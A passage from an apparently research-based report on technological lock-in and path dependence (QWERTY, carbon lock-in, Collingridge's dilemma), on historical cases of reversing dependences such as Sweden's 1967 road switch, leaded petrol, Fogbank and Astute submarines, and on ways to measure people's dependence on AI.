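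Increasing returns do not always lead to lock-in. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, notes that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption level off. The model also assumes that nobody owns the technologies or looks ahead. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis criticize this assumption in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, pointing out that someone who owned B and knew how it would improve could pay people to adopt it early. With Arthur's numbers, and treating values as constant within each group of ten, the owner would have to pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, or 90 in all. The owner could recover this by charging the fourth ten 3 each and the fifth ten 6 each. But this works only if the owner can foresee the improvement and afford to wait.

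### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged an alphabetical keyboard because his typewriter's metal arms kept jamming. The gun maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout. By the start of the 1880s the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals that could not jam in the same way soon appeared. Some had a main row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

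In David's account, touch typing made QWERTY the standard. It appeared in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on QWERTY from the start. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching keyboard, so each QWERTY typist gave employers a reason to buy QWERTY machines, and each machine gave beginners a reason to learn QWERTY. Typists could not easily relearn, but manufacturers could cheaply rearrange the keys, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

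David concluded that the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system". He pointed to a keyboard that August Dvorak, an American professor, patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had reportedly found that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no good evidence that Dvorak's keyboard was better than QWERTY. They restated their case for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). In a Navy study, 14 typists spent 83 hours retraining on Dvorak and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests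 alone cut the QWERTY gain by almost half, so the corrected gain would be somewhere around 50%, which removes much but not all of the difference. The rest could come from how the Navy picked the typists, which the study does not explain. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

A later test for the US government was unfavorable to the Dvorak keyboard. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of retraining, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on it. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had extra practice on QWERTY. Two other studies also found that typists had roughly regained their old speed after about 100 hours.

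These experiments were small, but they found similar retraining times. Dvorak's speed advantage is less certain. According to Puffert, the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite found an advantage of 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. If a typist gives up 100 hours of work to retrain and then types 5% faster, she needs 2,000 hours of typing to make up the loss, or about a year of full-time work. At 10% she needs 1,000 hours. The Navy's figure of ten days was therefore far too optimistic. A full-time typist might still gain eventually, but even that is doubtful, because she could have spent the 100 hours getting faster on QWERTY.

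Liebowitz and Margolis were less successful against David's account of how QWERTY won. They showed that QWERTY had serious competition. In 1888, for instance, Thomas Osborne typed 126 words a minute on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard. They also argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves. Puffert objects that they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was taking over, and that they never addressed the role of independent typing teachers.

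### Three degrees of path dependence

An outcome is *path dependent* if it depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees, which the keyboard can illustrate:

| Degree | Meaning | What it would mean for QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts but does no harm | Other keyboards are no better |
| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | Someone found a better keyboard only after typists had trained |
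| Third | People knew of a better option they could have taken, and did not take it | Everyone knows that switching together would more than repay the cost, but nobody moves |

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that path dependence is a market failure only when it is third-degree, meaning that people end up with a worse technology even though a better choice was known and feasible. They argue that such cases should be rare because someone could make money by fixing them.

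David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that third-degree path dependence is rare because of how it is defined. If switching would leave everyone better off, even after paying the full cost of negotiating and switching, it is hard to see why rational people would not switch. David uses "lock-in" for any stable state, good or bad, that people cannot leave without an outside shock.

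His stronger objection is that a different choice at the start might have avoided the cost of switching. Suppose a better keyboard is worth 80 more to an office than its current one, and retraining costs 100. Liebowitz and Margolis would say the office is right to keep the current keyboard, and it is. But if the better keyboard would have cost no more at the start, the early choice has still left the office 80 worse off. Managers can decide whether to switch now by comparing the benefit with the cost of retraining, but before they commit to a technology they also need to consider how much they would lose by choosing the worse one.

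David deliberately left historical cases out of his reply, so he did not defend the Navy study. Both sides accept that early choices can last. Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that a general switch to Dvorak would cost more than it gained still stands. He also thinks QWERTY is somewhat less efficient than the best alternatives, which Liebowitz and Margolis deny. Nobody has settled whether QWERTY first became dominant on merit or because more typists were trained on it.

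### When institutions do the locking

A better candidate for third-degree path dependence is the small coal wagon, which British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. Many of the small wagons belonged to coal mines, and the law made the railways carry them or pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. These obstacles disappeared after the Second World War, when the government nationalised the railways and the mines. Puffert is not certain that the case qualifies, because Scott did not work out what it would have cost to change the rules earlier.

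Governments can also create the early lead that Arthur attributed to chance. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this happened with nuclear power. Most civilian reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. Engineers adapted the design from nuclear submarines. During the Cold War, the United States wanted to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses, so it rushed the design into service before anyone knew which type was best. Engineers then learned from each light-water reactor they built, which made the same design the sensible choice for the next one.

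Cowan thought that other designs might have been better with as much development. This is difficult to check because nobody developed them as much. If one of them would have been better but the engineers of the time could not have known, this would be second-degree path dependence, and the loss may still have been large.

Gregory Unruh extended the idea from single designs to whole economies in *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000). He argued that industrial countries are locked into fossil fuels because companies, public bodies, rules and infrastructure developed together and now support one another. In the United States, for example, the federal government has put most of its fuel tax revenue into a highway fund since 1956. More roads encouraged more driving, which brought in more tax for roads. Suburbs, petrol stations, car insurers and driving schools grew up around the roads, and many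 people's jobs now depend on the roads staying.

Carbon lock-in resembles technological momentum, but Unruh emphasised the increasing returns behind it. Carbon lock-in also differs from lock-in in Arthur's model, where a large enough subsidy would get people to switch back. A driver with a free electric car still needs somewhere to charge it, and an electricity company may need a regulator's permission to build the connection. Several organisations have to change at about the same time, and some of them would lose money by doing so.

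### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) explains why it is difficult to prevent lock-in by acting early. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. In the first example from Arthur's model, B needs slightly more than 0.5 in extra value to win back its supporters when A leads by 13, but more than 44 when A leads by 100. A government subsidizing B would therefore pay almost 90 times as much for each adopter if it waited for better evidence until A led by 100.

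Acting early is also risky, because the government may back the wrong technology. Arthur warned that subsidies for the weaker of two such technologies are hard to get right, because a small subsidy achieves nothing and a large one can drive out the technology that was ahead. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct if they turn out badly, which does not require predicting the harm.

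The dilemma is less severe when people can learn about harm early, or when late change is expensive but still possible. Societies have sometimes moved away from technologies that were thoroughly established. Experiments can show some of AI's effects on learning within weeks. But nobody will know for years what happens to a profession whose newcomers have always had AI, and by then their older colleagues may have retired.

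### How strong the sources of lock-in are for AI

AI could become locked in for any of the reasons that earlier technologies did, but those reasons apply differently to lock-in to a single supplier than to lock-in to AI in general. The ratings below are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Source of lock-in | Dependence on one supplier | Dependence on AI as such |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Weak | Strong |
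| Networks | Weak | Moderate |
| Sunk investment | Weak for most customers | Moderate |
| Complementary products | Moderate | Strong |
| Rules | Strong in secure or regulated work, otherwise weak | Weak so far |
| Habits | Moderate | Strong where people lose skills or never learn them |

Changing AI supplier is usually much easier than changing keyboard layouts. A typist who moved to Dvorak had to retrain for about 100 hours, but someone who leaves one chatbot for another can type the same requests. She may need time to learn where the new model makes mistakes, but most of what she knows about using AI still applies. She also gains little from other people using the same model, because anyone can read the text it produces. In Arthur's model, reducing s from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the threshold from 12 to 600, so a supplier would need a lead 50 times as large before people who preferred a rival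 gave that rival up.

AI models also have owners, unlike the technologies in Arthur's model, so a company with a better AI model can offer low prices to attract customers. One supplier is therefore less likely to win by luck, as long as several can afford to compete. Supplier lock-in is more likely where customers have built many prompts and workflows around one model, as the Pentagon had in its Maven system, or where a replacement needs official approval. Lock-in could also grow if suppliers store years of a customer's instructions and history in a form that rivals can't use.

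Investment in AI mostly locks in the companies that build data centres, rather than their customers. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that data centres' power demand will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI taking around 70% of capacity. Once a company has paid for a data centre, it has reason to keep it running as long as customers cover the operating costs, even if it regrets having built it. That would help keep AI cheap. The effect should fade faster than it did with railways, though, because computer chips need replacing much sooner than track.

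Few rules currently require anyone to use AI. That could change within a team, as it did when the defence official turned away staff who had not run their work through AI. Such a requirement would matter much more if a court or tax office imposed it by accepting only documents in a form that people need AI to produce.

The strongest ties to AI form when people reorganise their work around it. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares the codes and channels that people in an organisation use to communicate with long-lasting equipment. An office that has spent years building its file formats, job descriptions and deadlines around AI has made a similar investment, even if it bought no equipment. The office could change supplier and keep most of that investment, but much of it would be useless without AI.

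Arthur's model leaves out the loss of fallbacks, which makes lock-in worse. In the model, an abandoned technology stays as good as it was, but working without AI gets worse as people stop doing it, because experienced colleagues retire, courses close and firms cancel their old databases. Let A now stand for working with AI and B for working without it, with the same starting values as before. If the value of B falls from 10 to 7, people who would rather work without AI choose A once it leads by more than 6, instead of 12. A second AI supplier would not prevent this.

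## What it took to reverse earlier dependences

People can undo some long-standing arrangements overnight, while others take years, depending on what has to change. They may only need to agree on a new *convention*, such as which side of the road to drive on, or they may have to *substitute one product for another* or *rebuild a skill* they have lost. The table compares six cases.

| Case | What people depended on | Who could decide to change | Substitute | What had survived |
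|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's change of sides | Everyone driving on the left | Parliament | Driving on the right | Nearly all the cars and most driving skill |
| Leaded petrol | A lead additive in car fuel | Each national government | Unleaded petrol | Cars, pumps and much refinery equipment |
| Dutch streets | Cars for everyday trips | Mostly city councils | Cycling, walking and public transport | Bicycles and people who could ride them |
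| US Navy navigation | Satellite positioning | The Navy's leaders | Sextants and the stars | Instruments, books and some practitioners |
| Fogbank | A secret material for nuclear warheads | The nuclear weapons agency | A new plant, or another material | A small pilot plant and a few records |
| Britain's Astute submarines | Experienced submarine designers | The Ministry of Defence | American designers | One shipyard with a much smaller workforce |

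In the last two cases, people stopped doing the work without handing it to a machine, and later found that they needed to resume it. A society that wanted to give up AI could face the same task, so these cases are useful evidence about recovery, though not about how dependence on a technology begins.

### Sweden changes sides

Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, although their neighbours on the Continent drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. No driver could safely change alone. Baldwin, an American highway official who wrote *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* soon after the change, traces the first bill in Parliament back at least 40 years. In a 1955 referendum 83% voted to stay on the left. Parliament voted for the change anyway in May 1963, by almost six to one, and the government then appointed a six-person commission to plan it.

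The change cost over 600 million kronor, or about $120 million at the time. Slightly more than half of this went to converting buses, trams and other vehicles, about 40% to streets and signals, and only about 5% to information and training. The government recovered nearly all of the cost through a special tax on vehicles.

Four years' notice reduced the cost of switching to right-hand traffic. Existing buses had their doors on the wrong side, and 4,020 of the 7,700 buses in service after the change were new. But more than half of the new buses replaced ones that operators would have retired anyway, and operators retired only about 1,000 early. Stockholm postponed new paving and traffic signals until it could build them for right-hand traffic, and this postponed work made up 15% to 20% of the city's costs.

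By contrast, officials' estimate of the cost rose over the decades of waiting, from 16 million kronor in 1943 to 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. Even if prices had tripled between 1943 and 1967, the first estimate would have come to only 48 million in 1967 kronor. Much of the rise probably reflects the growth in traffic, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict, although the early estimates may also have left out some costs.

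To switch the side of the road it drove on, Sweden stopped traffic in most of the country for five hours on the morning of Sunday 3 September 1967, and in Stockholm for 28 hours. Over the next two months, fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the season, and total accidents were about average. Sweden had also lowered its speed limits and put nearly 150,000 volunteers at pedestrian crossings, so the accident figures don't show that changing sides is safe without such measures.

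People's habits took longer to change than the road signs. The average driver slipped back to driving on the left at least once, and about twice as many pedestrians as before looked the wrong way first. The planners had considered training drivers in advance, but experiments suggested this would do more harm than good. Drivers who had practised on the right and then gone back to the left made more mistakes than those who had never switched.

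Nearly two months after Sweden switched to driving on the right, 57% of Swedes approved of the change and 20% were against it. Baldwin suspected that some had merely accepted the inevitable. Even so, the 1955 vote was a poor guide to how people would feel after the switch.

### Petrol without lead

Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Doctors warned of the danger almost from the start (Kannampilly, 2021, *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*). Drivers needed no new skill to switch to unleaded petrol, and refiners had to make the fuel differently but knew how. The United States, China and India had all stopped using leaded petrol by 2002.

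That year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign to persuade the remaining countries to stop using leaded petrol. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reports that most of the Middle East and the former Soviet states had stopped by 2003, most of Africa by 2006 and the Asia-Pacific region by 2007. Algeria was the last country to stop. Its energy ministry announced the end of leaded petrol in June 2021. The national oil company was to keep selling it until December, but stocks ran out in July.

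The last country took 19 years to decide to stop, and then stopped in about a month. UNEP could advise and apply pressure, but it could not order a government or a refinery to act. Refiners also had to pay for the change, while the benefits went to everyone who breathed the exhaust. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates the saving at $2.45 trillion a year, roughly 2.5% of the world's output. UNEP ran the campaign and had reason to choose a high estimate, but even a far smaller benefit could justify changing a refinery.

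UNEP's head of sustainable mobility, Rob De Jong, called leaded petrol "a huge mistake from the start", while allowing that people may not have known it at the time, in a history that UNEP published when the campaign ended. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, that would be second-degree path dependence. The doctors' warnings suggest that at least some people did know, and by 2002 ignorance was no longer an excuse for anyone. (Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, so even this reversal is incomplete.)

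### Dutch streets

Dutch cities spent the 1950s and 1960s making room for cars. In 1971 about 3,300 people died on the country's roads, more than 400 of them children, and parents soon began a campaign whose name means "stop the child murder". The 1973 oil crisis, when the government banned Sunday driving for some weeks, gave the protesters another argument.

The Dutch changed their streets gradually, whereas Sweden switched to driving on the right in a single morning. In 1976 the government gave legal status to the *woonerf*, a residential street where people may walk and play across the full width and drivers must go at walking pace. It also helped The Hague and Tilburg build trial cycle routes. The routes mostly attracted people who already cycled on nearby streets, and in the 1980s Delft tried a connected network instead. Councils changed other streets over the following decades, often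 when a road needed rebuilding anyway, so nobody can give a single date or total cost for the change.

The Dutch still had most of what they needed to return to cycling. Their towns were compact, many households still had bicycles, and most adults could ride. A city that had spread out around its roads, as Illich said Los Angeles had, would also have had to move homes and shops closer together.

The Dutch did not give up cars either, and they now own far more of them than in 1971. They reversed something closer to Illich's radical monopoly, because people who did not want to drive could again make everyday trips safely without a car. For AI, too, restoring a usable alternative may be more realistic than getting people to stop using it.

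### The Navy goes back to the stars

Celestial navigation is the closest of the six cases to AI, because a machine took over a skilled task and people stopped learning to do it. Navigators use a sextant to measure the height of the sun or a star above the horizon, and calculate the ship's position from that. The US Naval Academy taught the method for more than a century but stopped in 1998, three years after Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites became able to locate a receiver to within feet. According to TheBlaze (2015), which drew on a local newspaper's report, the Navy ended all training in the method in 2006. The Navy resumed training ship navigators in 2011, and the Academy resumed teaching the method in 2015. Courses for enlisted sailors were due to start in 2016.

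The U.S. Navy kept GPS and restored celestial navigation as a fallback. It was not responding to a disaster, and KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* points out that GPS had never been shut off. In its announcement, the Navy said that ordinary faults, such as electrical failures and satellite malfunctions, were likelier than a cyberattack to cause a loss of GPS.

The Academy restored much less celestial navigation training than headlines suggested. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, found that it had added a three-hour segment to a broader navigation course, and that the segment did not teach the core of a celestial navigator's work. Students can learn in three hours that the method exists, but not how to find a ship's position reliably in bad weather. Officers who trained during the gap will also keep rising through the Navy, and may one day supervise juniors who know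 more about celestial navigation than they do.

Celestial navigation could be relearned partly because people outside the classroom had kept practicing it. The Academy's own offshore sailing team used it in a race to Bermuda. Peter Trogdon, whose company sells sextants, told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that sales had plunged after GPS, but that a few thousand people a year were still buying sextants. The Coast Guard Academy's gap was much shorter. It dropped the subject only from 2005 to 2008, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

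### What losing GPS would cost

A sextant can replace GPS for navigating a ship, but not for steering a tractor or synchronising a telephone network. O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019), in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, estimated that GPS had brought ten American industries $1.4 trillion in benefits since 1984, and that an outage would cost more than $1 billion a day. The daily figure assumes a 30-day outage, and losses vary with the industry and the time of year, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS*. Farmers would suffer most if GPS failed during planting.

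Most of this is the lost benefit of GPS, as it was for Imran, the invented analyst whose skills had not faded. Its size would depend partly on how quickly each industry could return to older methods and, as RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* notes, on whether other countries' satellite systems were still working. Those systems reduce dependence on one supplier, but they would not help against a solar storm or a jammer that blocked all satellite signals at once.

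RTI International, which produced the estimate, says that the daily loss far outweighs the cost of building backups. But whether a backup is worth building also depends on how likely an outage is. A 30-day failure would cost about $30 billion. If one happened every hundred years, the expected loss would be $300 million a year, and a backup that prevented all of it would be worth buying if it cost less than that per year. If one happened every thousand years, the backup would have to cost less than $30 million a year.

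The United States switched off Loran-C, its ground-based navigation system, in 2010. In 2018 Congress passed a law calling for a land-based backup for GPS timing, but made it depend on funding. Six years later the Department of Transportation was still paying companies to test candidate technologies. Industries that had thrown away their old equipment could not have gone back to Loran-C right away if GPS had failed.

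### A material nobody could make

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76. The government made it in the 1980s, then closed the plant and dismantled nearly all of it. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed Fogbank again. By then almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the agency had kept few records of the process, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

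The NNSA recognised the danger from the beginning and had a sensible plan. It would build a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, use the surviving pilot plant to experiment in the meantime, and develop an easier material in case Fogbank failed. It did not fully carry out any part of this plan:

- The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for practice. Its schedule had no slack, and the builder and the agency disagreed about safety rules. The manager of the warhead programme had no authority over the plant's construction and could only pass complaints upwards.
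- The pilot plant lost its funding after 2003, when the agency moved money to more urgent programmes. Work resumed in 2004 but never reached the planned amount.
- The agency dropped the alternative material at the outset because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, which had passed nuclear tests.

In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches. Despite an emergency effort, it finished the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. GAO counted $69 million in extra costs: $22 million to fix Fogbank, $23 million for the alternative, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited. The new Fogbank plant had cost about $50 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*.

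Misplaced confidence partly caused the second and third failures. In its review of an earlier warhead programme, the NNSA had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

### Designing a submarine after a long gap

Britain built 26 nuclear submarines in the three decades after its first, HMS Dreadnought. But when it ordered the Astute class in March 1997, nobody there had designed one for almost 20 years. RAND's 2011 history of the programme, which the Ministry of Defence commissioned, reports that employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Many approved suppliers had left the industry, and most of the older parts the designers had hoped to reuse were no longer available.

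The ministry was cutting its own staff too, and kept four people at the yard to oversee the work, down from about 50 for the previous class. It gave responsibility for the design to GEC Marconi, a company that had never designed a submarine. Barrow still had some people who had worked on the previous class, but GEC Marconi's design team was at the other end of England and did not include them, so the team lacked experience that the country still had.

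By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late. The ministry renegotiated the contract, increased its presence at the yard and got help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of Electric Boat's designers and managers joined the work, a dozen or so of them in Barrow and the rest over a secure data link. One of them eventually ran the whole project. In 2009 Britain's National Audit Office estimated that the contract would cost £1.35 billion (53%) more than planned and that the first boat would be 57 months late. That boat, HMS Astute, entered the Navy in August 2010.

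The lost skill explains only part of that. The company changed hands, inflation was higher than expected, and new three-dimensional design software increased costs when both sides had assumed it would save money. But the lack of skill made some of these problems worse, because there were few experienced designers to adapt the software and the ministry no longer had enough experts to notice how badly the work was going.

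Electric Boat could help because the United States had kept designing submarines when Britain stopped. A few years later, the Americans faced their own gap in submarine design. In *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) compared keeping extra designers through the gap with letting them go and rebuilding the workforce later, and found that keeping them was cheaper. Costs were lowest with a minimum workforce of about 800 designers and engineers at Electric Boat and about 1,050 at the other American yard, though both numbers shifted by a few hundred depending on the assumptions.

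These are forecasts. Designers with nothing to design will lose their skill even if they stay on the payroll. Schank and colleagues preferred to start the next submarine early and spread its design over 20 years instead of 15, which would have kept designers working on an actual submarine.

### What the written records left out

Staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal article described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The new plant then made Fogbank that was purer than the original, but it did not work properly because it lacked an essential impurity. The staff had to change the process to put the impurity back.

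The NNSA denies that it ever lost the recipe for Fogbank. In a reply to critics, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it says that it had to rebuild a factory from scratch and that retirements made this harder. The two accounts can both be true, because the NNSA could have kept the recipe and still been unable to reproduce the material if the original ingredients differed in a way nobody had recorded.

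The original workers might not have been able to help either, if none of them had known that the impurity mattered. In that case, making and testing the material would have been the only way to solve the problem, even with better notes and interviews with retired staff. A plant that had never closed would have kept producing the right impurity without anyone understanding why.

Barrow's old submarine drawings had a different gap. They showed what to build but gave little detail about how, because experienced workers could decide that for themselves. Anyone working from those drawings alone would not have known the order in which to put a submarine together. The new software produced drawings with detailed steps, which at first confused workers used to the old ones.

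The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that American weapons scientists were writing down what they knew because they feared their skills were fading. Five years later, the NNSA still had few records of how to make Fogbank.

### Which reversals were slowest

The answer depends on when the clock starts.

| Case | Time before the decision | Time from decision to result | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
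| Sweden | At least 35 years from the first bill | 4 years | Over 600 million kronor |
| Leaded petrol in Algeria | 19 years from the start of UNEP's campaign | About a month | No total |
| Dutch streets | Several years of protest | Decades | No total |
| Celestial navigation | 5 years without training for ship navigators, 17 at the Academy | Unclear, and only a partial return | No total, but probably small |
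| Fogbank | About 10 years without production | 8 years | $50 million for the plant, $69 million in extra costs |
| Astute | Almost 20 years without a new design | 13 years from contract to service | £1.35 billion over the contract price |

Leaded petrol took the longest to end, counting from the first warnings, but most of that time passed before governments acted. Among the changes with a clear finish, rebuilding a difficult skill took the longest after the decision to do it. The Dutch took even longer, but they were replacing a whole country's streets a few at a time and had no deadline.

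The eight and thirteen years also include work that would have taken years in any case. The NNSA planned from the start to spend seven years on its first refurbished warhead, and a nuclear submarine takes years to build even when the builders have just finished another. The delays are better measures of what went wrong. They were one year for the warhead and almost five for the submarine, and lost skill explains only part of them.

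Skills are slow to rebuild because much of the work has to happen in order. Sweden could replace signs in every town at once, but Fogbank's makers had to build a plant and then make a batch before they could find out what was wrong with it. People who have lost a skill are also bad at estimating how long it will take to recover. GEC Marconi first set aside £451 million for unforeseen problems with the Astute, but the final contract allowed £133 million, and many of the experienced designers who might have objected had already left.

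Celestial navigation was easier to recover than Fogbank because it was a small skill with a public method, and navigators can check their answers against GPS. Many tasks that people now give to AI are similar. For example, an analyst who relearns how to write reports can compare her new reports with old ones. Other tasks are more like making Fogbank, where a mistake shows up only at the end of an expensive process.

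### Why six cases can't settle it

Six hand-picked cases can't show how often attempts to reverse a dependence succeed, or how long they usually take. All six ended in at least partial success, which is one reason people wrote about them. Probably no one would have audited a profession that tried to recover an old method and quietly gave up. Sweden's failed attempts are well known mainly because a later one worked.

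The cases also come from wealthy governments, and four of them involved help that might not be available with AI. The Swedish commission could ask a whole country to concentrate on one change. Refiners giving up lead could copy those who had already done so, and the Navy could learn from people who still navigated by the stars. The Barrow shipyard could ask Electric Boat for help, which would have been impossible if every shipyard had stopped designing submarines in the same decade. AI can take over many tasks in many countries at the same time, so a country might have to reverse several dependences at once, with nobody elsewhere to learn from.

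Unlike the earlier technologies, AI can help with its own replacement. An office that had decided to stop using AI could first use it to teach the staff, much as GPT Tutor gave Turkish students hints, or to turn years of files into a manual. This would not be possible after a sudden loss of all AI systems. The manual might also leave out something essential that nobody knew about, so the staff would have to try working from it while they could still get help.

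### What to measure before anyone needs to leave

The first thing to count is *surviving practitioners*, the people who have recently done the whole task without AI. Job titles are a poor guide, since officers who joined the Navy during its gap in celestial navigation training would also have been called navigators. If a tenth of the remaining practitioners leave each year and nobody replaces them, 35 out of 100 remain after ten years and 12 after twenty. Their ages and when they last did the task would show how much time is left to train others. It also matters whether they could be moved to where the work is, which Britain did not do with the designers at Barrow.

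The second measurement is whether a substitute has passed a test at the scale and speed the real task requires. The NNSA had a pilot plant, a plan and an alternative material on paper, but still discovered in the last months that it could not make what it needed. An organisation's test would have to use the people and tools that would be available when the substitute was needed. For a convention like Sweden's, where practising early did harm, planners would have to use simulators and test the signs, vehicles and instructions instead.

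The last is whether some body has the *authority to decide* and the money to carry out the decision. One check is to ask who could order the change, who would pay for it and who would settle a dispute between two departments. Sweden had an answer to all three questions by 1964, when the vehicle tax began. UNEP could not order the change, pay for it or settle disputes for Algeria, and the manager of the W76 programme could not settle an argument about the safety rules for his own plant.

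## Measuring dependence in people and organisations

The most direct way to measure dependence on AI is to have people work without it, but few employers want to lose the output. Researchers more often use questionnaires, and financial regulators look at contracts and exit plans. Several of these measures give the same result for a very good tool and a harmful dependence.

### Questionnaires

*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a questionnaire that measures two kinds of dependence on a language model. *Instrumental dependency* is relying on the model for decisions and mental work, and *relationship dependency* is treating it as a companion. People rate six statements for each kind from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), so each score runs from 6 to 36.

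| Half | Example statement | Average score | Internal consistency (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" | 21 | 0.84 |
| Relationship | "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" | 14 | 0.91 |

The averages come from 526 people in the UK who used a language model almost daily or said they depended on one significantly. Yankouskaya and colleagues began with 26 statements. They used half the sample to find which statements grouped together, and the other half to check that the same two groups appeared. People who trusted their model, welcomed AI or scored high for internet addiction tended to score higher for dependency. Those who enjoy effortful thinking tended to score lower for instrumental dependency, but the link was weak.

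The questionnaire has since worked fairly well in other languages. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) found the same two parts, though some of the relationship statements were stronger indicators in one language than in another. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) retested 55 people after a week to check whether their scores were stable.

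The high internal consistency and the Spanish result suggest that the questionnaire measures something consistently. It is unclear whether that something is dependence, because nobody took the AI away to see whether high scorers coped worse. Yankouskaya and colleagues discarded 14 statements, including one about performing equally well without the model, which is close to asking about withdrawal loss.

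They note that many of the discarded statements resemble symptoms of internet addiction, and take this as a sign that dependence on language models is something new. A simpler explanation may be how the discarded statements were worded. Seven failed an early check that people with higher overall scores also give each statement a higher rating. In all seven, agreement meant *less* dependence, and survey respondents often have trouble with reversed statements. Of the 12 statements that remain, 11 count agreement as dependence, so people who tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content will score too high.

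Other questionnaires draw more on research into addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale adapts the criteria for internet gaming disorder, including withdrawal and loss of control. *From assistance to reliance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the LLM Dependence Scale, which separates functional dependence from existential dependence. Functional dependence concerns efficiency and help with decisions, while existential dependence concerns identity and companionship and draws on theories of addiction. Zhang, Leng and Xu count discomfort at not being allowed to use generative AI as a withdrawal symptom, and using it "more frequently" as a sign of intensity.

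A very short-sighted driver with new glasses would agree with both of those. Yankouskaya and colleagues warn that such criteria may make useful habits count as a disorder, and say that a high score on their own questionnaire is not necessarily bad. Some questions about addiction are still worth keeping, because usefulness alone doesn't explain why someone would neglect their children or repeatedly try and fail to cut down.

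Imran, the invented analyst whose skills are intact, would probably get a high instrumental score because AI nearly doubles his output. Ruth, who can barely do her job without AI, might get a lower score if she hasn't noticed how much she relies on it. Similarly, the Turkish students who practised with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less. An employer could tell Imran from Ruth only by also testing how they work without AI.

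### The overreliance rate

Researchers can measure overreliance more objectively by having people answer a question, showing them an AI system's answer, and letting them change their own. Among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the *overreliance rate* is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the *underreliance rate* is the share in which the person rejected the AI's answer.

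| | AI wrong, person right at first | AI right, person wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40 | 100 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 12 | 75 |
| Kept their own answer | 28 | 25 |
| Rate | Overreliance: 12/40 = 30% | Underreliance: 25/100 = 25% |

In this invented example, AI corrected 75 mistakes and caused 12, so the person gained 63 right answers despite an overreliance rate of 30%. Neither rate means much alone, because a person can avoid underreliance by always following the AI, or overreliance by always ignoring it. People who have adapted well would have low rates of both. The 30% is imprecise because it is based on only 40 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%.

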